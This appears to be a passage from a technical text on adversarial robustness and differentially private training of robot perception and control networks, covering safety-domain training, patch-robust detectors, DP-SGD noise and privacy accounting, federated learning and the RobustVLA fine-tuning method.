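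The remaining option starts from a rule about behaviour, such as "never drive forward with an object 20 cm ahead". Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, call this safety-domain training. The engineer defines sets of inputs *D*₁ to *D*ₖ, each with a required answer *z*ⱼ, and training minimises

(1/*n*) · Σᵢ *L*(*y*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ)) + λ · (1/*k*) · Σⱼ [ max over *x* in *D*ⱼ of *L*(*z*ⱼ, *f*(*x*)) ]

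where λ weighs the rule against the recorded data. If each set is a small neighbourhood of a training example and *z*ⱼ is that example's label, the added term is ordinary adversarial training. The sets may also contain inputs that no one ever recorded, such as every possible lidar scan with something right in front of the robot.

PGD can search such a set for a violation but cannot prove that none exists. Interval bound propagation can prove this by passing a range of values through the network instead of a single input and computing a range that must contain every possible output. If the whole output range obeys the rule, so does the network. But the computed range is often too wide. Suppose *p* lies between 0 and 0.2, *q* lies between 0 and 3, and the network computes *p* − *q* in one layer and then adds *q* back. The true result is *p*, which is at most 0.2. Interval arithmetic puts *p*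 − *q* between −3 and 0.2, then adds a number between 0 and 3, which gives an upper limit of 3.2. Training against such bounds penalizes the network for violations that could never occur.

### A robot that follows hand gestures

Lechner and colleagues tested both kinds of training on a real four-wheeled robot. An operator switches it on and off with hand gestures, and while on, it follows the operator at about one metre. One network classifies camera images as idle, enable or disable. Another turns 541 lidar distances into one of seven motor commands.

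They adversarially trained the camera network with FGSM at radii 1 and 2, then counted how often the robot misread a gesture and wrongly changed mode across seven test scenarios. Radius 0 is ordinary training.

| Perturbation radius γ | Accuracy on attacked training images | Clean accuracy on validation images | Wrong mode changes on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
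| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

Adversarial training failed at radius 2, an invisible change of two steps out of 255. About 45% of the images belong to the idle class, so a network that always answered "idle" would have beaten the trained network's 32.5% under any attack. The likely reason for the failure is that Lechner and colleagues, who had only 1,825 training images, retrained just the last few layers of a network that others had pretrained without attacks. An attacker could still exploit all the earlier layers. The experiment is good evidence against adding adversarial training as a light final step, but much weaker evidence about adversarial training of a whole network.

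For the lidar network, they used safety-domain training with interval bounds, so each trained network came with a proof that it obeyed the rule. The rule had three versions, each covering every scan that the previous one covered. The table shows how many of the seven scenarios the robot completed correctly.

| Safety level | The network must not drive forward if | Clean accuracy | Scenarios passed |
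|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no rule) | 84.7% | 7 |
| 1 | three neighbouring beams read under 20 cm, and the others up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 |
| 2 | one beam reads under 20 cm, and the others up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 |
| 3 | one beam reads under 20 cm, and the others up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 |

The network without a rule was the only one to pass every scenario, but it was unsafe. Lechner and colleagues found a scan with a large object 10 cm ahead for which the network's output was still to drive forward.

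The collapse at level 3 is odd because the rule hardly changes from level 2. At both levels, the rule forbids driving forward when a single reading is close, and only the range of the other readings grows. A function that satisfies the rule and fits the recorded data should exist at either level, so the loose interval bounds are a more likely cause than the rule itself. Training was arguably the wrong tool for this rule. A few lines of code could block the forward command whenever a forward beam reads below 20 cm, with certainty and without affecting the network's accuracy. Safety-domain training makes more sense for rules that no one can write in terms of raw sensor readings.

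### Transient, conditional and systematic errors

A robot can cope with some errors much better than others, but a single accuracy figure does not distinguish them. Lechner and colleagues define three types of error, using a threshold above which a loss is unacceptable. A transient error is an isolated input whose loss is above the threshold while the loss on nearby inputs stays below it. A conditional error is a region of inputs where the average loss is above the threshold, although the average elsewhere is below it. In a systematic error, the loss is above the threshold everywhere.

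The camera network made transient errors, spread fairly evenly over the scenarios. These mattered because one misread frame was enough to switch the robot on or off. Requiring several frames in a row to agree would probably remove many of them. The lidar networks made conditional errors. At levels 1 and 2 they failed only while the robot was driving forward, which is the behaviour the rule restricts. Waiting for more frames would not help there, since the next frame comes from the same conditions.

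Lechner and colleagues also offer a proof that safety-domain training tends to cause conditional errors. Their theorem states that the average loss inside the safety domains is no higher than the average loss outside. The loss inside is at most a threshold δ, because training continues until the worst loss in every domain has fallen to δ. For the loss outside, the proof assumes that the average loss on the recorded data is at least δ and, reasonably, that a network does no better on new data than on its training data.

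The stated assumptions don't imply that second part. Lechner and colleagues assume that the total training loss, which includes the safety term, is at least δ. With δ = 0.1 and λ = 1, a loss of 0.02 on the recorded data and 0.09 on the safety domains add up to 0.11, which satisfies the assumption. The proof then shows only that the loss is at most 0.1 inside the domains and at least 0.02 outside.

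For ordinary adversarial training the gap is worse. Every training example lies inside its own domain, so its loss is at most δ once training has finished. The average can reach δ only if every example has a loss of exactly δ, so the theorem does not explain the camera network's errors. The theorem also compares two regions for one network, whereas an engineer would want to compare a network trained with the rule to one trained without it.

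Lechner and colleagues also argue that the new errors should lie near the edges of the safety domains, assuming that training on one input barely affects the network's outputs for distant inputs. (The printed condition puts the errors at least a certain distance away, but the argument only works if they lie within that distance.) Their results at levels 1 and 2 are consistent with this argument. At level 3 the robot failed even the simplest scenario, so the damage had spread much further.

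### Larger networks and a driving test

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) examined whether newer techniques would change the earlier conclusion. They trained 456 models and tried larger networks, smoother activation functions, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights), AWP, and vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate.

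One experiment tested networks in closed loop in a driving simulator built from real recordings. Each network predicted the road's curvature from a small camera image. The models were trained on summer and winter drives, and each then drove 100 simulated runs in each of summer, winter, autumn and night conditions. Most of the ordinarily trained models completed all 200 summer and winter runs without crashing, defined as leaving the road. Among models adversarially trained at a large perturbation radius, the larger convolutional network (7.7 million weights, against 440,000 in the smaller one) and the vision transformer did best, but none drove safely. No adversarially trained model could handle autumn or night, and adversarial training did the most harm in autumn.

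They also returned to the gesture task, this time retraining all the layers and collecting 459 new test images to imitate real use. They measured robust accuracy on the validation images, using a multi-step version of FGSM at γ = 8.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy, new images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (24 million weights) | ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial, γ = 8 | 51.8% | 60.7% |
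| ViT-Large (304 million weights) | ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | adversarial, γ = 8 | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| ViT-Large | adversarial, γ = 8, with AWP | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude, but the bottom row does not fit that conclusion well. The largest vision transformer with AWP was about as accurate on unaltered images as the same network after ordinary training. It was five points less accurate than the best network of any kind, but had robustness that the others lacked. Size alone was not enough, since the same transformer without AWP fell to 47.2%. The robustness was measured against one fairly simple attack, and nobody drove the robot with this network.

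There is a theoretical reason for the advantage of larger networks. Lechner and colleagues cite a proof that a network needs at least about *n* × *d* weights to fit *n* examples with *d* input values each and also change smoothly between them. The gesture data has 1,826 images with 196,608 colour values each, which gives 359 million weights, slightly more than ViT-Large has. Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so the practical requirement is probably lower.

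The lidar results barely changed. Networks with up to 5.7 million weights reached 78.7% clean accuracy at safety level 1 and 78.5% at level 2, and stayed below 54% at level 3. In the earlier robot trials, about 80% had appeared to be the minimum for acceptable behaviour.

### Detecting people since 2025

Newer work on object detectors reports much better results. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors against printed patches and then tested them on attacks not used in training, including clothes with a printed pattern that hides the wearer. This last attack is the main concern for a home robot, because it makes the detector miss a person.

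The method combines two sets of allowed changes. For each object in a training image, the program has a 50% chance of placing a square patch at a random spot on the object. It divides the patch into 64 cells, keeps the 32 where the gradient is largest, and lets their pixels change by up to 64 steps. It then adds noise of up to 4 steps to the whole image. The table gives average precision, a detection score out of 100 that counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. The attacker had full access to each trained detector.

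| Training of the detector | Unaltered photos | Printed patch | Repeating clothing pattern | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial, pixel noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Adversarial, patches and pixel noise | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Robustness lowered the score on unaltered photos by less than one point. Defences that filter the image or the network's internal signals, without adversarial training, scored 6 or less against both kinds of clothing. Training with patches alone also failed, scoring 35.4 against patches and under 2 against clothing, and larger patches did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues suspect that a large unrestricted patch destroys too much of the object for the network to learn from. Weak noise over the whole image leaves the object recognisable and still covers every place where an attack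 might appear.

Li and colleagues had 118,287 training images, compared with 1,825 for the gesture robot. Unlike the gesture robot project, they also started from a backbone (the part of a detector that extracts features from the image) already adversarially trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos. They consider this starting point essential, and they left out the popular YOLO detectors because no one had published a robust backbone for them. Most robot makers cannot afford to train a robust backbone from scratch, so in practice their choice of detector depends on which ones are available.

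The gains also vary between detectors. With the same training, DN-DETR scored 56.8 against the camouflage clothing but only 16.8 against the repeating pattern, while FCOS scored 26.0 and 55.1, respectively. Li and colleagues checked physical attacks on four recorded videos, which fall short of a closed-loop test, and their detector found the people in most frames.

How often to paste a patch also matters. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) warns that a detector that sees patches on too many objects learns to treat the patch as part of the object, and then reports objects where there are none. *IPG* (2025), another patch-training method, uses half attacked and half clean data to protect clean accuracy, much like the 50% chance in Li and colleagues' recipe. An attacker can also compute a new patch against the hardened detector, so a maker should expect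 to repeat the training with new patches after release.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes PatchCleanser, which defends image classifiers against adversarial patches without adversarial training. It masks different parts of the image and compares the network's predictions. If a patch is causing the error, some mask will hide it, and a second round of masking resolves the disagreement between predictions. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had 83.9% accuracy on clean images and a proven accuracy of 62.1% against any square patch covering 2% of the image. It needs many passes through the network for every frame, which a moving robot may not have time for.

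### Segmentation, and why weather needs separate work

Segmentation networks label every pixel in an image, for instance as floor, wall or person, and a robot uses the labels to decide where it can drive. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 76 segmentation models, and PGD-type attacks at γ = 8 made almost all of them fail completely. Segmentation models have become more accurate on unaltered images, but their resistance to attacks has not improved as quickly.

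Training segmentation networks on stronger attacks seems to make them more robust. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, first alter the pixels the network is least confident about, then spread the alteration to more confident ones. They report better robustness than from training on earlier attacks. *FSPGD* (2025) computes adversarial examples on one segmentation network that still degrade others after standard adversarial training, so the published scores of robust segmentation networks may fall as attacks improve. Training on those examples also improved robustness.

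Some methods that take less compute look robust mainly because they were tested against weak attacks. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness* (2025) trained networks on street scenes with textures swapped between regions, without any attacks. One type of network kept about 80% of its clean accuracy however strong the test attack became. That attack was FGSM, though, a single-step method that can greatly overstate a network's robustness, as the CIFAR-10 figures show.

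The failures in autumn and at night in the driving simulator were not limited to small networks. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* found only a loose link between segmentation models' resistance to attacks and their resistance to corruptions such as blur, fog and noise, and no link for the pixel-noise attacks that most adversarial training uses. Attacks and corruptions can also compound each other. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches that were not designed for object detectors lowered the average precision of YOLO-v8 from 36.7 to 33.4, and adding natural image noise lowered it to 15.9, though part of that drop would come from the noise alone. A kitchen at night gives a camera this kind of noisy picture, so the maker needs dim and grainy images in the training set, with patches pasted onto those images as well as the clean ones.

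## Private training of perception networks

If the maker trains the kitchen robot's perception network on footage from the 200 homes, DP-SGD can protect that footage. It changes only how gradients become weight updates, so it works with almost any network or task.

### One step of DP-SGD

*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) describes the standard DP-SGD algorithm. A record is whatever the maker chose as the privacy unit, and *N* is the number of records. Each training step runs as follows.

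1. Draw a random batch. In Poisson sampling, every record enters the batch independently with probability *q*, so the batch holds about *B* = *qN* records and its exact size varies.
2. Compute the gradient *g*ᵢ of each record separately. Ordinary training needs only the total, so this step takes far more memory.
3. Clip each gradient to the clipping norm *C* by multiplying it by min(1, *C*/‖*g*ᵢ‖). Gradients shorter than *C* stay as they are.
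4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add a random number to every coordinate of the sum, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ*C*.
5. Divide by *B* and move the weights against the result, scaled by the learning rate.
6. Add the step's privacy cost to a running total, and stop when the total reaches the budget.

Suppose a network with two weights is trained with clipping norm *C* = 1 and noise multiplier σ = 1, and a batch holds three records with gradients (3, 4), (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.6, 0.8). Their norms are 5, 0.5 and 1, so clipping changes only the first, to (0.6, 0.8). The clipped gradients add up to (0.3, 2.0). If the random noise is (−0.7, 0.4), the noisy sum is (−0.4, 2.4), which reverses the update to the first weight but not the second. Without clipping, the sum before noise would have been (2.7, 5.2), mostly from the first record.

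After clipping, adding or removing one record can shift the sum by at most *C*, so the noise can obscure that record's effect. Swapping one record for another can shift the sum by 2*C*, so the same guarantee under swapping needs twice the noise.

The software that keeps the running total is a privacy accountant. It gives credit for the random batch, since a record that is not in the batch cannot leak in that step. If a step on a known batch is ε′-private, the same step on a random batch has a privacy cost of

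ε = ln(1 + *q*(e^ε′ − 1))

With ε′ = 1 and *q* = 1%, each step has an ε of about 0.017. Adding this up over 1,000 steps gives 17, which is too pessimistic because the evidence an attacker gets from each step is random and partly cancels out. The total grows more like the square root of the number of steps. The advanced composition theorem bounds it at about 2.9, with 0.00001 added to δ, and modern privacy accountants give tighter bounds by tracking the full distribution of the evidence. Engineers usually choose ε and the number of steps first, then use an accountant to find the σ they need.

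### How large the noise is

Let *d* be the number of weights being trained. The noise has *d* independent coordinates of size σ*C* each, so its norm is about σ*C*√*d*, and after division by the batch size it is σ*C*√*d*/*B*. The signal is the average of the clipped gradients, and its norm is at most *C*. The noise is therefore at least

σ√*d* / *B*

times as large as the signal. With σ = 1 and a batch of 200, training all the weights of a 25-million-weight detector gives noise 25 times larger than the largest possible signal. Training only a final layer of 10,000 weights brings the ratio down to 0.5.

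Training can still work at a ratio well above 1 because the noise spreads over all directions while the signal points in one. Along the signal's direction, the noise is only σ*C*/*B*, or 0.5% of *C* in this example. The rest of the noise pushes the weights in directions that matter little, which does limited harm as long as each step is small. Keeping the steps small requires a lower learning rate and therefore more steps, each of which adds to the privacy loss.

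A larger batch helps less than the formula alone implies, because it also raises *q*, which increases the σ that the accountant computes for a given privacy budget. The table uses a common approximation for 10,000 records, 1,000 steps and a budget of about ε = 5 at δ = 0.000001.

| Batch size *B* | σ needed | σ/*B* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.0065 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.0032 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 0.0032 |

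Increasing the batch size from 100 to 1,000 halves the noise-to-signal ratio. Increasing it further doesn't help, because the ratio at this privacy budget settles at about √(*dT*)/*N*, where *T* is the number of steps. The approximation is too optimistic when σ is below about 1, so the smallest batch is worse than the table shows.

Most of the advice on private training follows from this expression. For the 25-million-weight detector, 1,000 steps and 10,000 records, the ratio is about 16. Training only 10,000 weights reduces it to 0.3. If the records are 200 households, the ratio is about 16 even for 10,000 weights. Public pretraining reduces both *d* and *T*, since a network that already has good visual features needs only a few of its weights adjusted, for fewer steps, and the pretraining uses none of the privacy budget.

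Ertan and van Dijk trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 25 passes through the data, with σ between 0.29 and 0.45. Their experiments show the trade-off between using large batches and taking enough training steps.

| Batch size | σ | Accuracy without noise or clipping | Accuracy with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

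Larger batches cut the accuracy lost to private training from 39 points to 18 and then 6, even though σ rose. The middle batch size still gave the best private network, because a batch of 4,096 leaves only 12 steps in each pass through the data, which was too few even without privacy. All training settings except the clipping norm were tuned without noise, so tuning them for private training would probably narrow the gaps.

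### Why batch normalisation has to go

Many camera networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts the batch's average from each internal signal and divides by the batch's spread. One bright kitchen photo changes that average, and so changes the network's output and gradient for every other photo in the batch. Clipping the bright photo's gradient therefore does not cap its influence, so the privacy proof fails. The layer also stores running averages computed from the training data in the finished model, with no noise added.

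Engineers can freeze a batch normalisation layer, so that it uses fixed averages from public pretraining, or replace it with a layer that normalises each record separately. In *Amplified Patch-Level Differential Privacy for Free via Random Cropping*, Durmaz, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) switched the layers off in their segmentation networks and froze them in two image classifiers. Freezing or replacing the layer can lower accuracy before any noise is added, so a fair measure of the accuracy lost to privacy compares the private network with the original design.

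One experiment fit batches of 200 street photos into memory by processing two photos at a time, summing the clipped gradients, and adding noise once per batch. This leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged.

### What privacy costs in finding people's joints

Pose estimation, which locates a person's joints in an image, gives one of the clearer measurements of how much accuracy private training loses. *Differentially Private 2D Human Pose Estimation* (Sivangi, Henderson and Deligianni, 2025) compares the same network trained with and without privacy. The network is a small vision transformer pretrained on COCO, a public collection of about 118,000 photos. The MPII collection, with about 40,000 labelled people, serves as the private data. Only the last of the network's four stages is trained, and the first three are frozen. The score is the share of joints that the network places within half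 a head's length of the true position.

Without privacy, the network scored 89.4%. The table gives its scores under private training.

| Private training method | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 63.9% | 78.2% |
| DP-SGD with projection | 78.5% | 80.6% |
| DP-SGD with blurred copies treated as public | 75.5% | 80.4% |

Plain DP-SGD lowered performance by about 11 points at ε = 0.8 and 25 points at ε = 0.2. These guarantees are strong, but they apply to individual images, and the kitchen robot's data contains thousands of images from each household.

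The network needed pretraining to be usable under DP-SGD. From a random start, the same network reached 76.9% without privacy but less than 10% with DP-SGD at a clipping norm of 0.1. The number of trained weights also affected the results. On Human-Art, a collection that includes paintings and sculptures, training every layer without privacy gave a higher average precision than training only the last stage (69.5 against 63.3). Under DP-SGD, training only the last stage was better, as expected from the √*d* in the noise formula.

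Projection reduces the same √*d* factor in the noise. The program computes gradients on a small set of public images, finds the *k* directions in which they vary most, and discards the part of the noisy update that lies outside those directions. The remaining noise has a norm of about σ*C*√*k*/*B*. Because projection happens after the noise is added, it uses no extra privacy budget. The public images should resemble the private ones, and in Sivangi and colleagues' algorithm they are a subset of the same collection, so the people in them get no protection. A robot maker would need to collect its public images from consenting volunteers or in a staged kitchen.

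The blurred copies weaken the guarantee much more, because the program adds noise only to the gradient from the sharp photo and uses the blurred copy without noise. The guarantee then covers only what blurring removes. A blurred photo of a kitchen still shows the room's layout and probably who is tall, who is in a wheelchair and how many people live there.

Combining the projection and the blurred copies gave 82.6% at ε = 0.8. Sivangi and colleagues describe this as recovering 73% of the accuracy lost to privacy, but that figure is measured against plain DP-SGD at ε = 0.2. Measured against plain DP-SGD at the same ε of 0.8, the method recovers about 40%. Training only on the blurred photos, without noise, gave 83.6%. If the blurred photos really are public, that network satisfies the same weakened guarantee perfectly, and it was one percentage point more accurate, assuming both networks were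 tested on the same photos. Projection with public images is therefore the more convincing of the two improvements.

At ε = 0.2, plain DP-SGD scored 5.9% with a clipping norm *C* of 1, 28.5% with *C* = 0.1 and 63.9% with *C* = 0.01. Sivangi and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which grows in proportion to *C*. This explanation is incomplete, because the signal from any record whose gradient is longer than *C* also grows in proportion to *C*, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. Reducing *C* helps if most gradients are already shorter than *C*, or if the learning rate is too high for the steps that the larger *C* produces. Engineers should therefore tune the clipping norm and the learning rate together, preferably on public data, since every tuning run on the private data uses some of the privacy budget.

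### Street scenes and the privacy of a patch

Networks for driving often train on random crops of large photos. If a face or a number plate lies outside the crop, that training step does not use it. Durmaz and colleagues use this to give a stronger guarantee for a smaller unit, the patch. In patch-level privacy, two neighbouring datasets differ only inside one rectangle of pixels in one image.

The chance that a random crop touches the rectangle is greatest when the rectangle is in the middle of the image. Along the width, that chance is

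(crop width + patch width − 1) / (image width − crop width + 1)

or 1 if the fraction is larger, and the same formula applies to the height. In Cityscapes, a set of German street photos, the images are 2,048 pixels wide and 1,024 high. With crops of 505 by 505 and a private patch of 10 by 10, the chance is 514/1,544 along the width and 514/520 along the height, which multiply to 33%. A batch of 200 from the 2,975 training photos includes any given photo 6.7% of the time, so the patch takes part in only 2.2% of the steps. The accountant can use 2.2% as the sampling rate and ask for less noise at the same ε. Training itself runs exactly as before.

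A crop that contains one pixel of the patch counts as containing the whole patch, because DP-SGD does not limit what a gradient can reveal about a single visible pixel. For the same reason, the bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions about the network.

Durmaz and colleagues fine-tuned two segmentation networks, DeepLabV3+ and PSPNet, on Cityscapes and on Audi's driving dataset A2D2, with privacy budgets from ε = 5 to 100. They measured mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. The table shows how much mIoU rose when the privacy accounting included cropping, compared with the standard accounting.

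| Network and dataset | Average gain over all budgets | Largest gain (ε ≈ 5) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes | over 40% | 81% |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | over 110% | 330% |
| PSPNet, A2D2 | 18% | 23% |

The gains are relative, and the largest mostly reflects how poorly the standard method did. A 330% increase multiplies the score by 4.3, and mIoU cannot exceed 100%, so PSPNet scored at most 23% with the standard accounting at ε ≈ 5. The gain on A2D2 was much smaller, probably because its 18,557 training images already make the noise matter less. The comparison covers two ways of accounting for the same private training and includes no non-private network, so it does not measure how much privacy reduces segmentation accuracy. Training was also unstable, and one of four DeepLabV3+ runs on A2D2 failed to learn under either accounting.

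Cropping improves privacy without reducing accuracy only where it suits the task. On small images of handwritten digits, 10-by-10 crops lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 26.0%, even with no noise added. Adding noise to the photos themselves gave a weaker privacy guarantee than cropping, even when the noise had a standard deviation of 1,000 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Home robots will gain little from this method. Its advantage vanishes when crops cover more than about half of the image in both directions, because every crop then touches a patch in the middle. For example, 400-by-400 crops of a 640-by-480 camera image give no advantage for any patch size. A face close to the camera also covers far more than 10 by 10 pixels, and the stated guarantee is too optimistic if the real private area is larger than the assumed one. The guarantee also applies to one patch in one photo, which suits a car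 that passes each pedestrian once much better than a robot that sees the same family every day.

### Federated training of driving networks

In federated learning, each car trains on its own recordings and sends only weight updates to a central server. The raw video stays in the car, but the updates and the finished model can still expose its contents. Federated learning is therefore not a form of differential privacy, though engineers can combine the two.

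In *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, Mia and Amini (2025) tested 14 ways of combining model updates from 20 simulated cars that learned to classify traffic lights. In the attacks, five of the cars sent malicious updates. One method, FLAME, clips the updates and adds noise, as DP-SGD does. It reached 99.4% accuracy with no attack and between 99.1% and 99.5% under the seven attacks. Plain averaging reached 99.7% with no attack but fell to 51.3% under an attack that plants a hidden trigger and magnifies the malicious updates.

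FLAME ran with ε = 3,000, which gives no meaningful privacy protection, so these numbers don't show how much privacy would reduce performance. The noise was meant to weaken malicious updates. To guard against leaks, Mia and Amini used multi-party computation, in which several servers compute the combined update without any of them seeing an individual car's contribution. This hides the updates in transit, but the finished model reveals as much about the recordings as it would have without multi-party computation.

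### Checking the ε that the software reports

Two results from 2026 bear on whether a maker can trust a reported ε. Ertan and van Dijk prove a floor for the noise. Let *M* be the number of batches in one pass through the data. Then either

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln *M*)

or an attacker can do much better than guessing whether a record was used.

The attacker in the proof knows every other record and sees every noisy update. For each batch, the attacker subtracts the known gradients and measures what remains along the record's own gradient, in units of σ*C*. If the record was not used, the *M* results are random draws from a standard normal distribution, and the largest is on average at most √(2 ln *M*). If it was used, the result for one batch is higher by 1/σ. When 1/σ is larger than √(2 ln *M*), the attacker only needs the largest result to tell whether the record was used.

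With 390 batches, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment with batches of 128, the floor on σ is 0.29. Below it, the attacker's false positive and false negative rates add up to at most 0.56, compared with 1 for random guessing. Even at the floor, an independent privacy accountant gives an ε of at least 19.5 after one pass and at least 219 after 25 passes. Because the floor depends on the logarithm of the number of batches, it falls slowly as the dataset grows, to 0.24 for 5,000 batches and 0.17 for 23 million.

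Under the theorem, collecting more data cannot give a good guarantee with σ = 0.2, but ordinary private training is still possible. The settings with batches of 1,000 in the earlier table have a σ of 3.2, far above the theorem's lower bound. The theorem assumes an attacker much stronger than someone who buys a robot and copies its final weights. The standard proof of DP-SGD assumes an attacker with the same view of training, so the maker cannot claim a smaller ε on the grounds that buyers see less.

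Ertan and van Dijk also note that most training software shuffles the data and cuts it into equal batches because that is faster than Poisson sampling, yet many developers report the ε that Poisson sampling would give. Earlier work found that shuffling can give a weaker privacy guarantee than Poisson sampling. Developers can correct the mismatch by using Poisson sampling or a privacy accountant written for shuffled batches.

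The division in step 5 creates another gap. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual proof covers the noisy sum but not always the noisy average. If the divisor is *qN*, it depends on the number of records, so adding one record very slightly reduces the noise in the average.

If the noise added during private training shrinks as the dataset grows, an attacker can use the size of the noise to tell whether a record was included. Suppose a developer trains a network with one million weights on 10,000 records for 1,000 steps. One extra record shrinks the noise by 0.01%. An attacker who sees every update and knows the other records' gradients has a noise sample for each weight at each step, or one billion in total. That is enough to measure the spread of the noise to within about 0.002% and detect the extra record, even if its own gradient is zero.

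Rounding can make the effect larger. Recent versions of Opacus, the DP-SGD library from Meta that Durmaz and colleagues also used, round *qN* down to a whole number. With *q* = 1%, the divisor is 100 for 10,000 records and 99 for 9,999 records. The noise then differs by 1%, which an observer can detect from a million weights in a single step. Wang and colleagues confirm that the standard guarantee holds when rounding gives the same divisor for both datasets.

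They also ran attacks on single training steps from four published private-training methods, and all four leaked more than their stated guarantees allow. Those tests used datasets of four or five records, where the effect is strongest, because the computation required grows quickly with the size of the data. They cite an earlier audit of Opacus that found leakage equal to ε ≈ 2.5 on a small dataset where the library reported about 1.2, but found the reported value accurate for large datasets. In practice, a robot maker with 10,000 demonstrations is unlikely to lose much to this flaw, because it reveals only the exact size of the dataset, and the attacker must have watched the whole training run.

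The repair is also easy. The maker can choose a divisor, such as 100, before counting the records and never change it. Or the maker can treat the number of records as public and state the guarantee under swapping, where both datasets have the same size, but the noise must then be twice as large. Either way, the maker should publish *q*, σ, the number of steps, the sampling method and the divisor along with ε, so that others can redo the calculation.

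## Robust and private training of control policies

Adversarial training of a control policy has to deal with errors that build up over time, because a mistake moves the arm to the wrong place and every later image shows the result. A perception network that misses a mug in one frame, by contrast, gets a new frame a tenth of a second later. Private training is difficult for a different reason. The record to protect is a whole demonstration, and a developer fine-tuning a VLA model may have only a few hundred of them.

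### How small action errors grow

Most VLA models learn by imitating a fixed set of recordings, which contain few mistakes or recoveries. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the models' fragility with a result from the theory of learning from fixed data. One mistake can put the robot in a situation that no recording covers, where it is likely to make more, so its total error can grow with the square of the task's length. A robot that practises while it learns can partly correct itself, and its error grows only in proportion to the task's length.

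Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step and never recovers from one. Over 160 steps, about the length of a LIBERO demonstration, it spends 12 steps off course on average. Over 320 steps it spends 46, nearly four times as many. If each mistake affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.16 and 0.32 steps.

VLA models seem to rarely recover from disturbances. π0 normally succeeds in about 96% of LIBERO trials. When Guo and colleagues disturbed its actions by 2.5% of their range, success fell to 52.4%, and at 5% the model failed completely. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead started the arm in a different pose, which cut π0's success from 94.2% to 6.6%. Moving the outside camera cut it to 15.8%.

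### Training against the worst action error

RobustVLA is a fine-tuning method that adds two terms to a model's ordinary training loss, one for disturbed actions and one for altered inputs. Both follow the min-max pattern of adversarial training.

The action term depends on how π0 produces an action. The model starts from random numbers *r* and moves them step by step towards a usable action, a technique called flow matching. During training, the program mixes the recorded action *a* with the random start, in proportions τ and 1 − τ, and the network *v* learns to predict the direction from *r* to *a*. RobustVLA shifts the recorded action by an error *s* and uses PGD to find the shift that makes the prediction worst:

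max over *s* of ‖*v*(τ(*a* + *s*) + (1 − τ)*r*, *o*) − (*a* + *s* − *r*)‖²

Here *o* consists of the camera images and the instruction. The shift may be at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 1.5% of the range.

Guo and colleagues interpret this term as a penalty on outliers, the actions that the model fits badly, but the algebra only partly supports this. Let *m* be the model's error for one joint. If we ignore the shift's small effect on the network's input, the worst shift turns the squared error *m*² into (|*m*| + 0.03)² = *m*² + 0.06|*m*| + 0.0009. The gradient of 0.06|*m*| has the same size for every nonzero error. The gradient of the ordinary loss *m*² is ten times as large at an error of 0.3, but only a third as large at an error of 0.01. The term therefore mostly makes the model more precise where it was already close.

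Shifting the recorded actions cannot teach the arm to recover, because the next recorded image still shows the result of the original action.

The input term trains the model to give the recorded action even when the program alters the image or the instruction, for example by rotating the picture or rewording the sentence. To choose which alteration to train on, RobustVLA treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of picking among options whose payoffs are unknown. The payoff of an alteration is how much it raises the model's loss. At training step *n*, the program picks the alteration with the highest value of

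average payoff + α · √(ln *n* / times chosen so far)

where α sets how much to favour rarely tried options. Suppose that after 100 steps with α = 1, image shift has a payoff of 0.5 and 60 tries, while image noise has a payoff of 0.3 and only 4 tries. Their values are 0.78 and 1.37, so the program tries image noise again. The program then also adds the worst pixel change within γ = 8 to the altered image.

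The table gives success rates on LIBERO for π0 and several versions of the method, averaged from the results of Guo and colleagues. The action column covers five kinds of disturbance, and the input column covers eleven.

| Fine-tuning | Undisturbed | Disturbed actions | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% | 44.5% | 73.2% |
| Randomly chosen input changes | 94.8% | 44.3% | 72.5% |
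| Action term only | 96.0% | 52.8% | 72.6% |
| Input term only | 94.9% | 48.5% | 85.3% |
| Both terms, no bandit | 94.9% | 53.3% | 79.3% |
| Full RobustVLA | 95.5% | 53.3% | 90.4% |

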